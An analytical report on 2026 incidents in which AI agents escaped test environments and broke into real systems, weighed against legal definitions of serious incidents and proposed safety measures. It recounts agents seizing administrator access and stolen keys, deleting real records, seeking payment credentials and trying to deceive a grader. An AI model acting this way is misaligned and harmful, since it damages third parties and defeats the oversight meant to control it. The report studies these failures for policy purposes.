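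The cases differ most in how long they stayed hidden.

| Agent | Incident | Disclosure | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January | September, to the public | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | April at the earliest | 30 July, to the public | Up to 4 months |
| Gemini | May | 18 September, to the public | 4 months |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | June | September, to the Australian government | 3 months |
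| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 3 to 10 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, police tip | July | 9 October, to the public | 2 to 3 months |

The Hugging Face attack became known quickly because the victim noticed it. Other victims noticed nothing, so disclosure depended on a company searching its own records. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. Other break-ins from the first half of 2026 may well remain undiscovered.

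### Why the harm stayed small

Hassabis said the incidents weren't that major because the systems "aren't that powerful yet". If this is the main reason, the records should show agents trying to do things that would cause great harm and failing because they lacked the skill.

The ExploitGym agents never found a general way to fool the grader, and many of their attempts to get further into other systems failed. But at Hugging Face they could have done much more harm than they did. They went from a single server to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. One agent obtained a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines. It held back because it identified "huge ethical risks" in its reasoning, but it kept using stolen login details.

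The other cases required even less skill. Anthropic reported that its models had got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Gemini needed only guessed or exposed login details. Any of these models could have seriously damaged an organisation with poor security.

The agents' aims explain more. Wijk and colleagues and Anthropic both found agents that were trying to complete a test or cheat on it, and an agent with that aim has little reason to destroy a company's data or demand a ransom. By contrast, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) described an attacker, probably motivated by money, who built a group of agents around an AI coding chatbot and compromised thousands of login details in under six hours. This misuse shows that agents of this generation can do a good deal of harm when someone directs them to.

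A harmless goal offers only limited protection against harmful actions. Mythos 5 needed an email address for its PyPI account and a phone number for the email address. To get the phone number, it tried to use payment-processor credentials and find cryptocurrency. Opus 4.7 deleted real records during an exercise whose only goal was to find a flag.

The choice of target also limited the harm. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold material about their test. An outage there would have inconvenienced many developers but probably wouldn't have endangered anyone's life. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of its name, which could as easily have belonged to a clinic, where an attack might have put patients at risk.

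Early detection helped much less. It did help on 19 July, when OpenAI's alert came the same day agents took control of its research computers. PyPI's automatic removal of the malicious package also limited the number of victims. But OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack only after it was over, and the victims in the Anthropic incidents noticed nothing for weeks or months.

Even Hugging Face's own defences came late. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. Hugging Face did not cut off the rest until the next day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process unexpectedly ended the runs, but they could not identify it. Unless someone at OpenAI stopped those runs because of the attack, Hugging Face was lucky that they ended when they did.

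Hassabis's explanation is therefore incomplete at best. It is partly right about well-defended targets. The agents on the message board found previously unknown weaknesses and together did things that one agent probably could not have done alone, so stronger models may get into systems that these could not. But a more capable model is not necessarily more reckless. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

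The agents' aims and the targets they happened to choose explain the limited harm better than a lack of capability does. If so, an agent no more capable than those of July could cause a major incident by entering a hospital's network during its task and treating the systems there as casually as Opus 4.7 treated its victim's records. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

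## What would count as a serious incident

In the published reports of the Dublin speech, Hassabis does not say what type or amount of harm would make an incident major. Two people could agree on every fact about an event in 2028 and still disagree about whether it proved him right. Lawmakers and international bodies have written definitions that could be used here, but they wrote them for other purposes, and Hassabis has not endorsed any.

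### What his own words suggest

Hassabis contrasted serious incidents with the break-ins of 2026, which suggests an agent that only enters a company's network, steals passwords or deletes a few records would not count as one.

His examples on other occasions suggest that he has physical harm in mind. He had earlier named cyberattacks on energy or water systems as the most obvious danger. In July, Axios paraphrased him as ranking biological and nuclear threats far above the year's cyber risks. The News International reported that in Dublin he wanted to borrow ideas from biology and the nuclear sector to secure AI systems. Both fields have safety rules designed for accidents that can hurt people far from where they start. The Dublin remarks are weak evidence, though, because he was discussing methods of protection rather than what might go wrong.

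He probably also had loss of control in mind. According to AFP's report in La Nación, he said new models should probably go through offline sandboxes first. That would help contain an agent that exceeds its instructions, but would do little to stop a criminal from using a model after its release.

Purely economic harm could also count. If an agent stopped a large bank from making payments for a week, Hassabis would be unlikely to call the incident minor, even if nobody was injured.

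### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains a definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49). The term covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption" in its management or operation;
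- someone infringes obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment did not change this definition. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the same wording as the older version on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

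Any one of the four results is enough to make an incident serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) pointed out that the word "any" implies no ranking among them, so a single death counts as much as the collapse of a power grid. The Act gives no figure for how much harm to property counts as serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also described the law as not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

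Read literally, "irreversible" would exclude a three-day blackout that engineers repaired completely, although a death during the blackout would still count. The clause on fundamental rights does not include the word "serious". Since the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, a small leak of customer records might qualify even if the blackout did not.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the kind of test in which most of the 2026 break-ins began. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory "or otherwise simulated environment". A hacking exercise that was meant to be simulated but reached the internet by accident fits neither category well.

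Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, extends this duty to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". That supports counting incidents that occur during testing, but a recital only helps to interpret an article and cannot override it.

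Lawyers disagree about which incidents the EU AI Act requires companies to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies might not have to report future incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that other lawyers contest whether the Act covers such cases at all. OpenAI's reporting doesn't settle the question. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, described one report that the Act may not have required. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems".

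### The EU code of practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary set of rules that makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can follow to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for a first report on each kind of serious incident, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

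| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The order of these deadlines seems to reflect how fast the authorities need to act. A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, and the authorities may still be able to limit a breach that is spreading between networks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarised the deadlines as depending on the severity of the incident, but that can't be quite right if a death has the longer deadline.

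The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3(49). It includes a cyberattack that causes a serious breach, even if nobody dies and nothing breaks. But the code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definition of any term that appears in both. On a strict reading, a breach is therefore a serious incident only if it also leads to one of the Act's four results. The more natural reading is that the drafters meant a serious breach to count by itself. Otherwise the category would do little except shorten the deadline for some incidents that companies already had to report.

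On the natural reading, OpenAI's five days began on 19 or 20 July, when its investigation connected the company to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended on 24 or 25 July.

The code defines a "near miss", its term for what Hassabis called a warning shot, as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A good example is the agent at Hugging Face that held a key capable of deleting the platform's machines but didn't use it. If a pattern of near misses seems connected to a serious incident, companies have to include it in a report, but the deadlines in Measure 9.3 do not apply to a near miss alone.

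### California and New York

American state laws set a much higher threshold for most kinds of harm. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines two relevant terms.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

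A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days. The term covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers even one death or bodily injury if it results from the developer losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights. A developer must also report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

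Oddly, an out-of-control agent that broke one technician's arm would cause a critical safety incident, but one that wiped $900 million of data would not, unless it had also deceived its developer.

New York's legislature passed a different test in June 2025, in the first version of its RAISE Act. That text defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours, even if no harm had occurred. Such an incident could be a model acting by itself in a way no user had requested, or a failure of important controls, if it was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

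Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 72-hour deadline and largely follows California's definitions. New York's original test is therefore no longer set to take effect, but it is still a useful example of how to define a warning shot.

### The OECD's scale

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a graded set of terms in May 2024. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. It becomes an "AI incident" when an AI system's development, use or malfunction harms someone's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. A "serious AI incident" involves a death or a serious form of those harms. This definition is close to the AI Act's. An "AI disaster",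 the most severe category, is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope with its own resources.

The European Commission (2025) adopted the OECD's distinction between hazards and incidents in draft guidance on reporting. The guidance covers high-risk AI systems but not general-purpose models, so it does not settle the argument about the 2026 break-ins. The distinction still helps in interpreting Hassabis's remarks. When he called the break-ins warning shots, he was treating them mainly as hazards, or evidence of what could happen, although some of them had already caused harm.

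### Three of the 2026 break-ins under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the largest break-in, the Claude exercise that probably did the most harm, and the Gemini case, which seems to have done very little harm. New York's row uses the original 2025 text because the amended version should produce the same results as California's.

| Definition | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini |
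|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Unclear. The agents put private data in public storage, but the harm may not have been serious, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. | Unclear. The model deleted real records, but from a small database, and the Act may exempt the test. | Probably not. Google reported no damage. |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, on the natural reading. The agents gained administrator-level access and stole keys. | Probably. The model reached a company's live data and deleted some. | Unclear. Gemini entered a protected system but reportedly took nothing. |
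| California, critical safety incident | Probably not. The attack injured nobody, and the agents' attempts to fool a grader count only if they show a greater catastrophic risk. | No. The model injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. | No. Gemini injured nobody, and no report mentions deception. |
| New York's original text, safety incident | Probably. No user asked for the attack, and hundreds of agents organised it among themselves. | Unclear. The instructions were to hack a company, though not this one. | Probably not. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real. |
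| OECD, AI incident | Yes. The agents copied private code and data. | Yes. The model destroyed data. | Probably not. Without actual harm, this is a hazard. |
| OECD, serious AI incident | Unclear, because no one has shown how much harm the leaked data did. | Probably not. The known loss was small. | No. Google reported no damage. |

The answers for the Hugging Face attack range from a clear yes to a probable no, and those for Claude Opus 4.7 from a clear yes to a clear no. Most of the difference comes from whether a definition treats a break-in as harm in itself. The EU code does so for serious break-ins, whereas California's law mostly covers incidents that injure people or cause enormous losses.

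The Hugging Face entry under California's law depends on the agents having spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist. The test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so California's exception for tests designed to provoke the behaviour probably doesn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that the agents can't have subverted monitoring that wasn't there, and the state could answer that their willingness to try shows the greater risk.

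The entries under the AI Act would be clearer if the public knew more about the data the agents copied. If Hugging Face's private datasets contained Europeans' personal information, copying them might count as a serious incident under the part of the Act's definition that covers fundamental rights. Even then, someone would have to work out whose obligation had been infringed, since EU data-protection duties fall on organisations and not on software.

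### Had serious incidents already happened?

Hassabis was arguably predicting something that had already happened. Under the EU code's definition, the Hugging Face attack three months before he spoke was a serious incident, and the worst of Anthropic's break-ins probably was too. If so, his warning that such incidents could happen within two years was worthless as a forecast, though it may still have been useful as advice.

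Hassabis probably meant physical harm or very large economic harm, which none of the break-ins is known to have caused. This reading fits his remarks about power, water, biology and nuclear safety. It would also explain why he contrasted future incidents with those of 2026, which he said weren't that major even though they included the break-in at Hugging Face.

One weakness of the reply is that it relies on Hassabis's own judgement of which incidents were minor. His laboratory's models had broken into three companies in May, so he had an interest in describing the year's incidents as small, and Hugging Face might have described them differently.

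But he was forecasting something worse than the hacks, whether or not he judged them correctly. If a forecaster calls this year's floods minor and predicts worse ones, another flood of the same size would not fulfil the prediction, though people whose homes were damaged may resent the word "minor". The objection is a good reason to reject a low threshold, but it doesn't undermine the warning.

### A low, a middle and a high threshold

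The low threshold, taken from the EU code, is a serious cybersecurity breach by an AI agent. It can't test this forecast, because agents had already caused such breaches when Hassabis made it. It would be a good measure of whether incidents are becoming more frequent, because such breaches are fairly common, companies that signed the code have to report them, and investigators can usually establish whether an intruder got in.

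The high threshold uses the scale in California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. Such an event would clearly be major, and it would match the gravest dangers Hassabis has mentioned. Human attackers have already caused losses of this size without exotic weapons. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, although much of that was lost business, which may not count as property damage under California's definition.

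However, the high threshold is stricter than Hassabis's warning. He described incidents growing from "not that major" to major, and many incidents could be worse than a few stolen datasets but cause fewer than 50 casualties. If an agent disabled a hospital's equipment and three patients died, newspapers would connect the deaths to his warning, and he would probably agree. The high threshold would wrongly count his forecast as unfulfilled in that case.

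The middle threshold, based on Article 3(49), is the best of the three. From here on, a serious incident is one in which an AI agent's actions directly or indirectly lead to at least one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious harm to property or the environment, with $100 million as the minimum for financial loss.

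The definition covers released and unreleased models anywhere in the world, because Hassabis did not limit his warning to Europe or to finished products. It omits the Act's fundamental-rights criterion, which has no minimum severity and which the 2026 break-ins may already have met.

The $100 million figure is a tenth of California's and does not come from any law. It is roughly what a bad cyberattack can cost one large company. The British retailer Marks & Spencer, for example, expected a 2025 attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million. The $100 million includes lost business as well as repairs, which is broader than the Act's wording. Counting lost business also solves most of the problem with "irreversible", since a blackout or port closure long enough for people to call it major would usually cost more than $100 million even if engineers restored everything afterwards.

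The single death is the weakest part of the middle threshold because "indirectly" is a loose word. People already use agents for so many tasks that one could contribute to a death in an ordinary way, for instance by booking the wrong appointment for a sick patient. That would meet the definition but have little to do with the break-ins Hassabis was discussing. A death should therefore count towards the forecast only if it follows from an agent gaining access or taking control without authorisation, or from a person using an agent to attack someone. The second case is misuse and fits the warning less well, so any score should list it separately.

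## Whether security is being strengthened

Hassabis's warning applies only if companies and governments fail to do more to secure AI systems. By early December 2026 they were doing more than when he spoke, but most of the new measures were voluntary. Most also gave outsiders more information about the laboratories without limiting what AI agents could access.

### What Hassabis asked for in Dublin

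In his most specific request, Hassabis said new models should probably be tested first in sandboxes with no outside connection, according to AFP's dispatch in CR Hoy. AFP linked the remark to models from other companies that had escaped from their test environments. Google's record was only somewhat better, since some of Gemini's test environments had been online by accident.

OpenAI and Anthropic thought they were already using offline sandboxes, so a call for them adds little unless someone checks that they really are offline. An agent built to book trains or write code also has to use the internet eventually. Hassabis said only that offline tests should come first, which leaves room for connected ones later.

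Biology and the nuclear industry have long experience of such checks. The News International reported that Hassabis saw a lot of work to do in applying ideas from these fields, but it gave no examples. One likely example is the biosafety system, under which laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four levels, so a team studying Ebola has to take far stricter precautions than one growing baker's yeast. Another is nuclear regulation, under which a government regulator licenses a plant before it starts up and sends inspectors afterwards. In both fields the rules apply while the dangerous work is going on. The break-ins of 2026 mostly began in tests that a company or its contractor had set up and checked by itself.

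Hassabis also wanted a certification process that was "proportionate with the risks as we see it" and could change quickly as the technology changed. Biosafety levels work roughly this way, with light rules for most work and strict ones for a few dangerous projects. His phrase does not make clear who "we" are, or whether a company could keep selling a model that failed certification.

Hassabis said the world would eventually need an international framework. 刘 reported that he had in mind a standards body that would write safety rules for AI systems. He already held this view before the break-ins, which gave him new evidence for it. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported that he said rules for AI had "to be international" in February 2025, after a summit in Paris at which the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety. He was already pessimistic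 about the chances of this, and compared the problem to climate change. A year later, at a summit in Delhi, he asked for urgent research into AI's threats and "smart regulation" of "the real risks", according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026).

### The July essay

Hassabis had published a much fuller plan on 14 July, three months before the summit, in an essay called *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States go first by setting up a standards body for the most advanced models, which other countries could later build on. He based the idea on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street. The financial industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

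The AI body would also get most of its money from industry, partly because testing large models requires expensive computers and well-paid staff. It would choose benchmarks and decide which scores make a model "Frontier-class". A laboratory with such a model would voluntarily share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test the model for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security was involved. It could also check agents for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety rules.

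Once these tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The large laboratories would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers could not train models to pass them. Hassabis suggested revising the tests every quarter at first.

The body could build on existing government testers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), for instance, described the company's work on evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and similar institutes elsewhere.

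The plan's main check comes just before release, but most of the 2026 break-ins happened during testing. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review before release would not have covered it. In fairness, the essay appeared two days before the public learned of the attack. Hassabis did want frontier laboratories to maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet important staff and pay for enough safety research, but he would only have encouraged these practices. His call in Dublin for offline sandboxes more directly addressed the risk of break-ins during testing.

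Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories if the situation became serious enough. He didn't say what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide. Letting a supervised body decide has a practical advantage, because rival companies that privately agree to slow down may breach competition law. In September, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slowdown.

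Hassabis reportedly did not sign a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for restrictions on AI. His own plan would eventually keep a model that failed its tests off the US market, so not signing doesn't show that he opposes restrictions. People decline to sign open letters for many reasons, including a dislike of the wording.

Axios reported that before publishing his plan, Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, who he said agreed with it "at a high level". He hoped the proposed body would be working by the end of 2026. Amodei preferred a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The two men agreed that Washington should regulate their companies and differed mainly on who should have the authority.

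The US government was already intervening, with few established rules. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Two days after the essay appeared, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) quoted Owen Larter, who runs Google DeepMind's frontier AI policy work, as hoping that the administration's executive order process would lead to a "durable framework" for testing models before deployment.

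### Smith and Virkkunen

In Dublin, Brad Smith of Microsoft called for AI systems to have built-in "safety brakes" so that people could shut them down or at least slow them, especially where they ran critical infrastructure. Microsoft had proposed much the same thing to European lawmakers in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), so his call is poor evidence of how far the year's incidents had changed anyone's mind.

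It is also unclear who would operate the brake. The News International described it as something for users, whereas Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, described an emergency brake for developers. The difference would hardly have mattered in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was both developer and user. But OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until about a week later, and a brake is useful only once its operator knows that something has gone wrong. Smith also called for incident reports, which would help operators find out.

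Just before the summit, Brad Smith told reporters that companies and governments had to "act with urgency" to create "real and effective safety standards", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). At the summit, he said his industry had to get over its "allergy" to regulation. Smith and Hassabis both ultimately wanted global rules. Hassabis had chosen the United States to lead in July, while Smith wanted Britain in charge, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*.

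Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told reporters that competition among AI companies was so intense that none of them seemed to be putting enough time and resources into testing its models. She added that the EU had asked all the main AI companies for information about their safety and security measures.

刘 reported a narrower inquiry, in which the Commission's AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of tests and entered real systems. The two reports may describe separate sets of letters. If only OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions about break-ins, the Commission had left out Google, which had confirmed its own cases less than a month earlier.

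Another commissioner, Michael McGrath, conceded that the EU could not regulate AI alone because the technology crosses borders. European officials can demand documents from an American laboratory that sells in Europe, but they have less control over what it does in its own test environments. They may not even have a clear right to be told when such a test goes wrong, as the dispute among lawyers about the AI Act shows.

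### What had changed by December 2026

A measure is "proposed" if someone has asked for it, "promised" if those who would have to carry it out have agreed to do so, and "in force" if it is already operating. Every general rule that Hassabis, Smith and Amodei asked for was still only proposed in early December, though companies and governments had taken other steps.

The broadest American commitments came from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the Accord also covers existing systems. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January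 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make the Accord easy to check, unlike most voluntary promises. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have no common criteria to audit against. The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. An auditor who read only a company's policies would probably have passed the tests in which Claude and Gemini escaped, because those tests were described as offline.

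Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The day after the Dublin speech, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

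The bank comparison makes both arrangements sound a little stronger than they are, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. This is still probably the most useful of the new measures for finding out about incidents. METR's staff had already shown in their work on the Hugging Face attack how much outsiders can learn from a few days inside a laboratory.

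Only one of the measures directly reduced what agents could access. On 9 October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The suspension is close to what Hassabis asked for five days later, but it applies to only one company, which can reverse it at any time, and it doesn't bind outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

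The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious failures. The requests for information were an early use of these powers. They don't require any developer to build a better sandbox, but a developer that expects further questions has a reason to build one.

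The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is much weaker. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China and Google did not sign. Less than a month earlier, Google's chief adviser on global AI questions had told an audience in Dublin that the industry must do more.

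| Measure | Start or deadline | Status in early December 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sandboxes for all new models | None | Proposed | No |
| Hassabis's US standards body | He hoped for the end of 2026 | Proposed | Not at first |
| Risk-based certification and an international body | None | Proposed | Unclear |
| Smith's safety brakes | None | Proposed | He wants new laws |
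| EU enforcement powers | August 2026 | In force | Yes |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access in internal evaluations | 9 October 2026 | In force | No |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Announced 15 October 2026 | In force | No |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Announced mid-November 2026 | Agreed, first phase | No |
| Paris Call | Signed 9 November 2026 | Promised | No |
| White House Accord, safety teams and auditors | 31 December 2026 | Promised | No |
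| White House Accord, minimum standards | 31 January 2027 | Promised | No |

Some of this work began before the speech. The EU's powers, the Accord and Anthropic's suspension were all in place by 14 October, and Anthropic must have arranged METR's access before the announcement. Hassabis cannot claim credit for these steps, but his condition was that people do more, whatever their reason. By December they had done somewhat more, which is the test in Reuters' wording of the condition. The result is much less favourable under AFP's wording, which concerns whether the measures are appropriate.

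Most of the measures are forms of scrutiny. Auditors, embedded evaluators, information requests and shared alerts make it harder for a company to overlook or hide an incident, which is valuable because some of the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed for months. Scrutiny can also prevent incidents indirectly, if companies take more care when others are watching. But apart from Anthropic's suspension, few of the measures would directly hinder an agent. An agent that reaches a hospital's network can do its damage in hours, and an audit might not describe it until months later.

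More measures may follow. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Irish Times' *AI catastrophe could disrupt food supply, financial system in 2027* (2026) reported that on 8 December in Washington, Smith presented a new Microsoft framework on oversight and legal accountability.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think proposals like these mainly serve the companies that make them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase "regulatory capture" to attack a plan that Amodei published in November, not Hassabis's essay, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

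Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The usual worry in AI is that Google or Anthropic can easily withstand audits, legal bills and a month's delay, which a young competitor may not survive. If the large companies also pay for the regulator and help write its tests, they can steer the tests towards what their own models already do well. The safety rules would then mostly protect these companies from competition.

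Several features of Hassabis's plan fit this description. Industry would supply most of the money, and the frontier laboratories would help design the first tests. The rules would also cover openly released models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with the models Google sells. Hassabis told Axios that the "frontier" label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". Companies also have commercial reasons to want rules. In July, Smith complained that "without rules, businesses can't plan", according to The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026).

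The essay appeared months before Sacks spoke, but it contains a partial reply. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, so the cost would fall on the companies best able to pay it. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority, which the essay does not promise. The body would answer to the US government and eventually write its own tests.

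The exemption is a good answer for most small companies, but less so for a startup that catches up with the leaders, because it loses the exemption just as it becomes a serious rival. Much would depend on who sets the benchmark scores. An independent majority on the board would help, but Hassabis unfortunately left it out of the written plan.

Amodei's waiting period is harder to read as self-serving, since it would hold back the companies with the strongest models, including his own. It could still benefit Anthropic, because the leading companies would keep their positions if they all had to wait. But companies a few months behind could use the time to catch up, so the rule might as easily help Anthropic's competitors.

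Even if the charge of capture is correct and the large laboratories benefit, the measures could still improve security. Safety rules that keep amateurs out of aircraft manufacturing benefit both aircraft makers and passengers. The White House's own approach is open to a similar objection, because each company hires its own auditor under the Accord. This gives the laboratories more say over who examines them than they would have under Hassabis's standards body.

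## How the warning fits Hassabis's other predictions of 2026

Between December 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis gave dates for several other AI dangers and, more often, for AGI. His dated predictions of danger all point to 2028. At first he put AGI in the 2030s, but by October 2026 he thought it might come as early as October 2028. The Dublin warning therefore covers roughly the two years before the earliest date he gives for AGI.

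### Earlier predictions of danger

In December 2025 Hassabis told Axios that attacks on energy or water systems were probably "almost already happening". This described the present more than it forecast the future, and the word "almost" makes it hard to prove wrong.

On 14 July 2026, the day he published his essay on a US standards body, Hassabis gave Axios a timeline for worse dangers. He said that within 18 months (by 14 January 2028), open models could have the hacking abilities that AI models had at the time, along with far more dangerous biological and nuclear abilities. No government could recall such a model once people had downloaded it.

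The 18-month figure comes from Axios' paraphrase, which covers several dangers that need not arrive at the same time. The best closed models could already hack well in July, so open models only had to catch up. The biological and nuclear dangers probably require abilities that no model had yet shown. Hassabis also stressed that the large laboratories' own future models would be risky.

He said much the same to the news site Semafor in mid-2026. The AI Corner's newsletter *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* quoted him as expecting biological, nuclear and other risks "maybe in the next couple of years", but its own heading changed this to two to three years. None of the newsletter's quotations supports the AGI dates in its title.

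The July and Dublin predictions concern different events, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate estimates of the same risk. January 2028 falls inside the Dublin window, which closes on 31 December 2028, leaving almost a year for someone to do harm with a dangerous ability in an open model. If a terrorist group used such a model to make a pathogen in 2028, the July prediction would look prescient, but the Dublin warning would gain little support because it was mainly about agents doing things nobody had asked for.

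### The history of "warning shots"

Hassabis used the phrase "warning shot" for different things over five months. In May he applied it to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose power had surprised businesses and governments, as Axios reported. He was worried then about how unprepared people were for the speed of progress. In the Semafor interview he described hacking in general as "a kind of warning shot for humanity", with biological and nuclear threats to follow. He had told Axios much the same on 14 July.

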